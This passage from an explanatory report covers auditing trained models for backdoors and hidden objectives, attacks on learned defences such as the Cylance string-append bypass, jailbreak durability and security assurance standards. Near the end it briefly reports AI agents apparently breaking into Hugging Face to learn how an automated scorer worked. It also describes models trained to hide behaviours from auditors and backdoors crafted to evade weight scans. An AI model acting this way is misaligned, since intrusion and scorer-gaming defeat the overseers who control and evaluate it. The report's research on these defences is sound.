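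*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the probes' reported score as above 99%. This means that more than 99% of the time, a probe would rate a random prompt that activated the backdoor higher than a random normal prompt. But a probe reacts only when the trigger arrives, so it could protect a system in use, but an auditor could not use it to find the trigger in advance. The experimenters had also built the backdoors themselves, and another attacker's backdoor might leave different traces.

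The evidence on removing backdoors is mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's activations improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also note that Hubinger's backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though Hubinger's team had not planted them during pretraining.

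### What interpretability tools read

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers, called activations, represent. One tool, the logit lens, translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to infer what each feature means from the text that activates it. Some other tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary language, and others change the activations to see how the output changes.

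Information can be readable in a model's activations even if the model does not use it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse-autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the model's main internal pathway suppressed the switch.

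These tools also depend on which prompts the auditor chooses, because activations exist only while the model processes an input. If no prompt comes close to the trigger, the activations may contain no sign of the backdoor.

### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to recover the trigger for hidden behaviour from the model itself. It first tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples memorised during training. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and attention.

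*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

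A method that doesn't find the exact trigger can still give an auditor a good idea of where to look next. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. When the trigger consisted of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method identified role-play as an archaic character.

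*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads only a model's parameters, without running the model. In two small language models, it correctly identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew which parts of the model the scan examined, it found none of 16 backdoors. The researchers tested eight of those models and found that hiding the trigger had not weakened the backdoor, which still worked every time. Traces of the trigger remained in the parameters of another eight, so a better scan might find them until attackers adapt to it too.

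### Auditing games

A trigger scanner looks for one type of hidden behaviour, but auditors often do not know which type to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an unknown objective. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, which are the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. It was trained to do this even where the ratings were mistaken.

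Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to bring out the behaviour and searches of the training data. Because only one team had restricted access, its failure could be due to the team as well as the restriction.

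Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

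| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus raw text completion, with many prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus messages the model writes as if it were the user, with many such prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat plus answers whose opening words the auditor writes, with many such prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

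The three best tools were all black-box. They work because a model trained not to confess in its answers may still reveal something when it continues a document or writes the user's next message. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, but gave little or no benefit on models trained on example conversations. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent often failed to use them or could not tell useful evidence from noise. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

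In one respect, even the 58% figure overstates how useful the agent would be in a real audit. The researchers knew the right answer, whereas a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which of them, if any, was correct. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Why finding one hidden behaviour is not enough

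An auditor in one of these games can stop after finding the planted behaviour, but a real auditor does not know how many hidden behaviours a model has. If a model had two and an audit had an independent 58% chance of finding each, it would find both only about a third of the time. Finding one might also mislead the auditor, because an attacker could plant an obvious backdoor to be found and removed while a subtler one remained.

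Auditors can estimate how much a method misses by planting behaviours and counting how many it finds, but the estimate applies only to behaviours about as hard to find as the planted ones. Text completion with many prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time on AuditBench models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Its advantage over chat was much smaller for models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confession. An attacker would presumably choose whichever training method made the behaviour hardest to find.

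A tool that helps find one hidden behaviour may also make another harder to find. When the agent had summaries of tests from Petri, a separate auditing program, it identified models that defer excessively to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Using several tools therefore makes sense, but no number of unsuccessful searches can show that a model has no other hidden behaviour.

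### What access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and emphasises its advantages: the answers come from the actual system, the method works whatever is inside it, and the developer takes fewer risks than with deeper access. These positions are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

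AuditBench's best tools worked without examining the model's internals, but they required more access than public chatbots usually allow. Auditors had to write the beginning of the model's answers or run it without the usual chat format. Auditors also need the parameters to use probes and sparse autoencoders, scan the weights for triggers or fine-tune a copy. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' study had the training data as well.

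All of this together would still not reveal the white-box backdoors described in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. To rule them out, an auditor would need reliable evidence of how the model was trained, including where the random numbers came from. The client could supply those numbers itself and require proof that the company used them. This works best if the company provides only computing power, because the client has much more to check if the company also chooses the training method.

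### Using understanding to write proofs

Interpretability could eventually provide stronger evidence than a list of suspicious features. In 2024 Gross and colleagues used it to write mathematical proofs about small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short sequence. Without any insight into such a model, proving how accurate it is means running it on every possible sequence. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are

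$$64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

of these, and each further number multiplies the total by 64.

Someone who knows how the model works can write a shorter proof. If the model attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most, a proof can bound the error from each step without checking every sequence. Gross and colleagues developed 102 proof strategies and tested them on models trained with 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful account of how it works gave a tighter bound on its accuracy.

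This is a promising alternative to the general verifiers described earlier, because a proof can use whatever structure training has produced in a particular model. But these transformers had only one layer, and their task has an exact right answer for every input. Even in models this small, Gross and colleagues found that minor irregularities left out of a simple explanation add up through the calculation and weaken the bound, which they identify as a key challenge for the method.

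## How do attackers find and use learned weaknesses?

An auditor wants to find every weakness in a model, but an attacker needs only one and can often keep trying until something works. Attackers search by probing, which means sending inputs to the deployed model, or to a copy or substitute, to learn where it fails. The effort this takes depends mostly on what they already know about the model and on whether anyone notices the probing.

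### Five hundred tries

Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike, gave a simple example at a workshop, which appears in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious files, and an attacker tries 500 times to get one past it. The detector stops all 500 with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

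$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

An attacker facing a detector that catches 99% of attempts has an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. If the detector caught 99.9%, the chance of a success in 500 tries would fall from 99.3% to 39%, but 5,000 tries would bring it back to 99.3%. Krasser concluded that defenders need to make attacks require more resources.

The National Academies add in a footnote that the calculation treats the tries as independent. In practice they rarely are. Five hundred slightly altered copies of one malicious program may all fail for the same reason. If they amount to only ten independent tries, each with a 1% chance of working, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%.

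Dependence can also help the attacker, because he may learn something from a failure. In the earlier example, a detector accepts any file with one particular value in an eight-byte field, and finding that value by random guessing would take centuries. But if the detector also returned a score that rose with each correct byte, the attacker could work out the bytes one at a time, in at most $8 \times 256 = 2{,}048$ tries. Real detectors rarely reveal this much, but an attacker still learns more from a numerical score than from a verdict alone.

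Rate limits slow an attacker down. At ten tries a day, 500 tries take 50 days, and the developer may retrain the model in the meantime. Detection can do more. Let $s$ be the chance that a try succeeds, and $q$ the chance that the defender notices a failed try and shuts the attacker out for good. Each try then ends in success with probability $s$ and in a lockout with probability $(1-s)q$, and otherwise the attacker tries again. His overall chance of success is

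$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)q}.$$

If $s$ is 1% and $q$ is 5%, this comes to about 17%, however many tries he is willing to make. If he can use ten accounts in turn without anyone linking them, his chance rises to 84%. The defender therefore has to link accounts that belong to the same attacker, as well as detect attacks. Neither rate limits nor detection affects an attacker who can test his own copy of the model in private.

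### Ways of learning about a model

The most direct way to learn about a model is to query it, and enough answers can let an attacker rebuild part of it, which is called model extraction. In the earlier example of a linear malware detector with 1,000 inputs, each exact score gives one equation, so 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate every weight and the constant term.

Extraction is much harder when a large network returns only yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries at most one bit of information. A model with as many parameters as Gopher takes up more than four trillion bits if each parameter uses 16, so a million answers could not determine it. However, the attacker doesn't need the whole model, because a rough copy may share some of its mistakes.

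An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data and search it for weaknesses without querying the target. An input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task, though Hoffman notes that this depends on how closely the substitute matches the target. The attacker needs only some weaknesses to carry over, as they did between the language models that Chang and colleagues compared. If each weakness has an independent 30% chance of working on the target, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, and a defender is much more likely to overlook ten attempts than 500.

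Attackers can easily learn some things about a system. Companies describe their methods in patents, conference talks and research papers, and anyone can buy a commercial product and study it. For a system that is not on sale, Hoffman thinks the best source may be the place where its developers train it. An attacker who stole the training data could build a close substitute for the model, and one who stole the parameters would have the model itself.

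| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Verdicts, and sometimes scores | The parameters and every step of the calculation |
| How he improves an input | Trial and error, or a substitute model | By calculating which changes help most |
| Number of tries | The defender can limit and watch them | Unlimited, and invisible to the defender |
| After the model changes | He can query the new version | He has only the old version, which may still serve as a substitute |

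Hoffman reports that researchers have had more success against antivirus systems with white-box attacks than with black-box ones. But black-box access was enough in the poisoning experiments by Severi and colleagues.

Many attackers and testers have partial access to a system. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and switch off individual safeguards to test the others separately. With this help, testers will probably find a weakness sooner than an outsider would, so their results give a cautious estimate of how long a defence will last, provided that no outsider obtains the same information.

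### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how a learned weakness could defeat a commercial antivirus product. The product came from Cylance, a company BlackBerry had recently bought, and used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. Ashkenazy and Zini wanted to know whether a product that relied mainly on machine learning could withstand a determined attacker.

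According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers chose Cylance because it was well respected and its product was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, which was harder to obtain. They took about a week to analyse Cylance's product, develop the attack and write it up.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers who said they were not AI experts studied Cylance's malware detector, using patents, public talks and a copy of the software. They could see the exact score that the product gave any file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. The model based this score on 7,000 features. Many of them would have been very hard for an attacker to change, but a large number depended on whether the file contained particular strings of text, which are easy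 to add.

The product also kept a short list of programs to treat as exceptions, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the game to stop false alarms and had later retrained the model to classify it correctly. The model had learned to treat text from the game as strong evidence that a file was harmless. Adding this text to a malicious program could reverse the verdict without changing what the program did, and it raised one hacking tool's score from −852 to 999.

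The researchers reported that the method worked on all ten programs in a list of the top malware for May 2019. They then tried it on 384 malicious files, and Hoffman and SecurityWeek both put the success rate at about 84%. A stronger version worked on 340 of the files, or 88.54%. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software flaws, reports that Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%. It notes that an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate.

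An ordinary test would probably have missed this weakness, because a test set of real malware would include few files, if any, that contain text from a game. Attackers have no reason to add such text until they learn that it helps.

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without telling Cylance first, because it did not consider the weakness a software vulnerability. Three days later, the vendor denied that the bypass was universal and said that it got around one anti-malware component in certain circumstances (BlackBerry, 2019). The company had added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

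The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" gave attackers enough freedom to fool the model again. It based this on successful attacks against similar neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, but said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder.

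In September, BlackBerry announced the results of a test of the fix, which it had asked the testing company SE Labs to run. SE Labs altered several types of common malware using Skylight's technique and some others, and the new version of the product caught every variation. BlackBerry did not say how many files were tested, and the test covered only techniques that SE Labs thought to try. That month, Skylight Cyber said that its original attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. The two claims are compatible because SE Labs tested the business edition.

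Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that a quick block on the known text would be easy to defeat. To remove the bias, he said, Cylance would have to choose its features differently, rely much less on text, retrain the model and validate it thoroughly. Skylight and the CERT Coordination Center both recommended combining machine learning with older detection methods, so that an attacker who fooled the model would still have to evade those.

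### How long current safeguards last

Anybody with an account can probe a chatbot, and several companies let government testers do so before attackers can. The fortyfold increase in effort that AISI reported in December 2025 comes from tests of only two models. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one.

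A single model can be much better protected against some kinds of misuse than others. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on difficult science questions explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

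Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their searches. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter than requests about biological weapons, since defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red-teaming for both subjects before the model's release in April, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Yet The Decoder reports that AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the public evidence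 does not establish that OpenAI fixed the weakness.

OpenAI reports better results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can reduce its value by trying repeatedly. If every attempt were independent and had the average chance of success, an attacker would need six attempts for a 95% chance of getting past GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and these figures cover only the model's own refusals. They also come from a fixed set of tests, which Nasr and colleagues found can be a poor guide to new attacks.

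OpenAI's other changes deal more directly with persistence. Its monitoring can now take several conversations into account, so an attacker gains less by spreading his attempts across them. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. These measures make it easier to notice an attacker and harder for him to continue, which matters as much as the refusal rate in the calculation above. OpenAI also retests Astra with the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and uses automated attackers to look for new ones.

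A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards when somebody breaks them, but it can't do this for a model whose parameters it has published. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. Anyone who downloads the parameters also has permanent white-box access.

### Why states might break in early

An attacker who can download the target doesn't need to break into anything, but few outsiders can even query military and government systems. In 2021, Hoffman argued that if states relied on machine learning to defend such systems, both attackers and defenders would have new reasons to break into each other's networks long before a conflict.

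To fool a detector reliably, an attacker has to know a specific flaw in it. If the detector is inside a closed network, a substitute model may match it poorly, and repeated queries could alert the defender. The most reliable approach may be to break into the defender's training environment before the detector is deployed and steal the data or the model. With enough access, the attacker could also create a flaw by poisoning the data or planting a backdoor.

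Defenders have a similar incentive, because retraining a model against one attack can leave it open to others. A defender who does not know what to expect has to prepare for a vast range of attacks, while one who has seen the adversary's tools can train the model against them, or write an ordinary rule that recognises them and distribute it to many systems at once. US Cyber Command already publishes malware it discovers so that private companies can block it. The surest way to see an adversary's newest tools may be to break into the adversary's network, or another network the adversary is using.

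The victim of such an intrusion would struggle to tell what the intruder wanted, because spying on a network and preparing to attack it can look the same. Suppose a government discovers that someone has broken into the system where it trains its detector. The intruder may have found a fatal flaw, or may only have copied the model to improve their own defences. The government cannot quickly tell which, since no test would show that the detector has no flaws left to exploit. In a crisis, Hoffman argues, it might assume the worst and act first. The intruder would also have a reason to hurry, because a carefully prepared attack could stop working when the defender next retrains the model.

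Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. Hoffman assumes that machine learning can provide sophisticated, automated cyber defence on a large scale, at least for leading powers such as China and the United States, and that what researchers have learned about attacking machine learning will continue to hold for the main methods in use.

He also considers what would happen if researchers learned to make models robust. Defenders would have less reason to spy on attackers. But attackers could no longer count on finding a flaw in a finished system, so they would have more reason to sabotage systems during development.

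### How the argument has held up

The assumption about attacks has held up well, since researchers still break most defences they examine closely. The main change is that some attacks now take hours instead of minutes. This could strengthen Hoffman's argument about attackers, because inside knowledge of a model is more useful when flaws are harder to find from outside.

Automated defence is harder to judge. When Hoffman wrote, machine learning mostly did narrow tasks in support of human analysts. Some of these systems worked well, according to their developers. Alex Kantchelian of Google told the National Academies workshop about a system that flags unusual access to internal documents. It had caught employees collecting documents for a competing business, with very few false alarms. At the same workshop, the head of an email security company suggested that phishing by email could stop working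 within three to five years, but it is still common. There is little public evidence that any state has the defences Hoffman imagined, which would reconfigure a network during an attack without human help.

AI tools can also reduce a defender's need to find out which attacks an adversary has prepared. In July 2026, AISI described using frontier models to look for incorrect settings in its own research platform. An engineer can usually correct such a mistake directly, without retraining anything or knowing an adversary's plans. Automated red-teaming similarly lets a model's developer discover attacks without breaking into anybody's network to steal them, although they may not be the ones the adversary has prepared.

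Attackers can use the same tools. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, though according to The Decoder, it is an open question whether the model can defeat well-defended systems. Safeguards on the leading models delay attackers for only a limited time. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models had about the same cyber skills as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

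There seems to be no publicly documented case of a state breaking into a network to learn the flaws of a machine-learning defence, or to learn about an attack on its own defence. This is weak evidence against Hoffman, because states rarely disclose such operations and the victims may not know the purpose. The closest public parallel may be the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents apparently broke in mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. METR's investigators could read what the agents wrote during the attack, but still reached only a tentative account of the motive. A government that discovered an intruder in its training systems would usually have much less evidence.

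## What does security assurance rest on, and what do standards ask of trained models?

The Anderson Report, a 1972 study for the US Air Force, described "tiger teams" that broke into computer systems and told the vendors how they had done it. As Irvine recounts in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, the vendors' repairs usually introduced new flaws, which the teams quickly exploited. The study concluded that no amount of repair would give users confidence in a system that its designers had not made secure from the start.

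*The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* (Tinto, 1992), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, added that nobody can tell when this "penetrate and patch" process is finished. A team may stop finding flaws because the system is strong, or because the team has run out of skill or endurance. The same doubt applies when testers fail to jailbreak a chatbot.

### A mechanism small enough to analyse

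The Anderson Report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource against a set of rules. The monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that are demonstrably complete. Without complete analysis and tests, a flaw could remain in the monitor, which would then apply the wrong rule to every request.

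Suppose a company uses a trained malware detector as the monitor that decides which programs may run. Ordinary code can send every program through the detector and stop other programs from changing its parameters, although poisoned training data could have corrupted it before anyone installed it. The detector fails the third requirement because, even though its file may be small, nobody can completely analyze what it does with every combination of 2,568 input numbers.

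The reference monitor enforces a policy that someone else must supply. Irvine calls a requirement for "security" meaningless unless it specifies security with respect to what. Tinto warns against replacing the policy with a list of features, because the evaluation then becomes circular. If a buyer asks for a neural network trained on ten million files, an evaluator can confirm that the product contains one, but the buyer still does not know whether it stops malware.

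### From a requirement to the code

In conventional assurance, an evaluator traces each requirement through the design and code to the tests. An antivirus product can contain both ordinary code and a trained model, so we can compare two of its requirements.

| Link | "A quarantined program must never run" | "The product must flag ransomware" |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | People can state it exactly | Whether a program is ransomware may depend on whether the owner agreed to the encryption |
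| Design | One module stores the files in a form that cannot run | Developers choose the input features and the type of model, but give no part of it the job of recognising ransomware |
| Code | A few functions, which a reviewer can read | Parameters, none of which anybody can match to the requirement |
| Tests | Attempts to run a quarantined file by every route in the design | A sample of known ransomware |

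An evaluator can also follow the left-hand column backwards. If a line of code in the quarantine module serves no requirement, the evaluator can ask why it is there, and may discover something that an attacker or careless programmer has added. Evaluators cannot trace a trained model's parameters back to requirements in this way.

Because large systems are hard to understand all at once, Tinto recommends dividing the security policy among the parts of a system, evaluating each part against its share, and then checking that together they enforce the whole policy. This works because the designers derived each part's requirements from the policy, rather than connecting unrelated parts and then asking what policy they enforce. Training a network does not assign such requirements to its parts. Interpretability researchers look for parts with recognisable functions after training, with no guarantee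 that any exist.

### What the Common Criteria levels require

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The current version, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each level adds to the evidence required by the one below.

| Level | Main additional evidence | Attacker considered |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against the product's documentation, and a search for publicly known weaknesses | Not specified |
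| EAL2 | A basic design and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests, and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | A modular design and the source code of the security functions | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation and a better-structured architecture | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies and a simple, layered design | High |
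| EAL7 | A formal specification and high-level design, with independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

A higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) means that evaluators had more and better evidence, not that the product has more security features. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is probably the highest level a developer can economically reach with an existing product. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis.

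A trained malware detector could pass independent tests against its documentation, as EAL1 requires. At the higher levels, its developer could hand over every parameter but could not explain how those parameters implement the design, and EAL6 requires a complete mapping between the design and the parameters. The standard does not let a vendor claim a level "minus" one of that level's components, so a vendor cannot claim "EAL6 except for the neural network."

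The vendor can, however, choose which security functions the evaluation covers. A certificate for an antivirus product might cover its updates, quarantine and access controls but leave out the accuracy of its verdicts. Such a certificate would be useful and honest, but a buyer who looked only at the assurance level could easily misunderstand what it covers.

### seL4

The strongest example of conventional assurance is probably seL4, a microkernel. This is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the size of the project at that point:

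- The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C.
- The proof took up 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every line of C it covered. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it.
- Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools. The team thought it could repeat the work in less than ten.
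- Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification phase found another 144.

The developers have since extended the proofs, which in some configurations cover the machine code that the processor runs and show that the kernel stops one program from changing another's data or obtaining its secrets without authorisation. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel. This evidence comes from the project itself, but the contrast suggests that the proof, and not only the team's general care, reduced defects.

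seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on the guarantee. The proofs assume that the assembly code and start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as modelled, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something secret by measuring how long operations take.

The developers regard this list as a strength because an auditor can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. An assumption for a malware detector is also easy to write down, such as that the files it scans will resemble the test files. But an attacker can make that assumption false whenever he likes, and nobody can list all the other learned rules that the detector's good results depend on.

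seL4's developers test even the code they have verified. Some of these tests check whether the specification matches what they intended, which the proof cannot show. A specification can therefore differ from what its developers intended in ordinary software too, but seL4 at least has a precise specification that people can read and criticise.

### Ordinary software and people are not fully verified either

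Hardly any software meets the standard of seL4, so holding trained models to it may seem unfair. If people rejected every system that was not fully verified, they would have to stop using most computers. A modern web browser has millions of lines of code, and its developers find and patch flaws much as vendors did in 1972. Irvine blamed the shortage of highly secure systems on customers who accept insecure ones and managers who will not pay for anything better.

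But programmers can usually repair ordinary software locally, whereas retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere. Programmers also generally know what each function is for, even without a complete specification, so they can recognise a mistake in it. An evaluator may recognise a wrong output from a trained model but has no way to recognise a wrong parameter.

These differences are matters of degree. Some old programs are so tangled that every repair breaks something else, and a small decision tree is easier to read than most programs. But a company that depends on a small piece of badly written software can pay someone to rewrite it and prove it correct, while at present nobody could do this for a malware detector at any price.

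The comparison with people is harder to answer. Nobody can read a bank clerk's brain, no document specifies everything a clerk should do, and a clerk may well draw the wrong lesson from training. Banks still employ clerks, relying on references, past conduct and the fact that a dishonest clerk could lose his job and perhaps go to prison. They also limit what any one clerk can do, which is possible for a model too.

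Past conduct is weaker evidence about a model than about a clerk if the developer keeps replacing the model with retrained versions. With a private copy of a model, an attacker can also try 10,000 tricks on it overnight, which is impossible with a clerk. A trick that works on one copy will usually work on every identical copy, whereas a lie that fools one clerk may fail on another.

Human supervision does not solve the problem either. Kroll and Berzins note that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective because they come to depend on the automation, grow tired of alarms or lose their skills through lack of practice.

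### Does a learned flaw count as a vulnerability?

Ordinary software has a well-established process for handling flaws. A researcher typically tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and then somebody publishes the details. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each published flaw an identifier, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) helps companies decide which flaws to deal with first. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop on whether learned flaws fit this system. At the time, most known attacks on AI models had taken place in research settings, so participants had little practical experience to draw on.

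Musser and colleagues adopted a definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A design decision can cause a vulnerability even when the code contains no mistake. The Cylance bypass therefore fits the definition, although Skylight Cyber did not regard it as a software vulnerability.

It can also be unclear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which may defeat a facial recognition system whether or not the wearer intends it. They add that fixing a learned flaw may be expensive or infeasible, so developers may leave a model in use with a known flaw and try to reduce the risk in other ways. This undermines the usual arrangement, in which the finder keeps a flaw secret until a patch is ready, because there may never be a patch.

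Flaws are also hard to track because a model can have many versions. Some companies update their models continually, and others fine-tune separate copies for different devices, so an attack or a fix that works on one version may not work on another. An entry in a database of flaws could be out of date within weeks.

The severity of a learned flaw is also hard to express. A typical software flaw works reliably once an attacker meets its conditions, but a learned flaw may work on only some inputs. The researchers and the vendor reported very different success rates for the Cylance bypass.

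The workshop's participants saw no need at that time to change anti-hacking laws, and wanted security specialists to experiment with extending the existing processes to AI. Some of this now happens. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's testers broke them, although AISI could not confirm that the fix worked.

### What standards accept as evidence

Official bodies have not found a substitute for a complete specification. They mostly ask developers for evidence of how they built a model and for tests of the finished model.

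NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, catalogues attacks and known mitigations. It emphasises that the mitigations have limits and that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. A developer who follows the report's advice can show awareness of known attacks, but cannot claim on that basis that the model will resist new ones.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed an approach called learning assurance because engineers cannot trace a requirement to a model's individual parameters as they can to code. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent those conditions, controls and documents the training, and verifies the trained model. The developer must verify the model again on its final hardware, because converting it to run there may have changed its behaviour.

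AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Its six stages run from defining the scope to deployment. One precaution is to keep the final verification data away from the people who train the model. In 2022, Kroll and Berzins described assurance cases for AI as ad hoc. A method like AMLAS makes the arguments more consistent and their gaps easier to see, but it cannot supply missing evidence.

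The European standards body ETSI has published a baseline security standard for AI, with 13 principles that cover a system's whole life. It requires threat assessment, records of data and models, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. These requirements are sensible, and an outsider can check most of them, but they mainly concern what the developer does rather than what the model has learned.

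Evidence about training deserves more weight than it often gets. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) observes that developers often base claims about a model on inspecting it after training, and recommends collecting evidence during training instead. Such evidence is probably the only way to rule out a backdoor that inspection cannot detect. But it doesn't show which of many possible models the training produced. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained by the same procedure could all have had equally good training records, even though their weaknesses differed.

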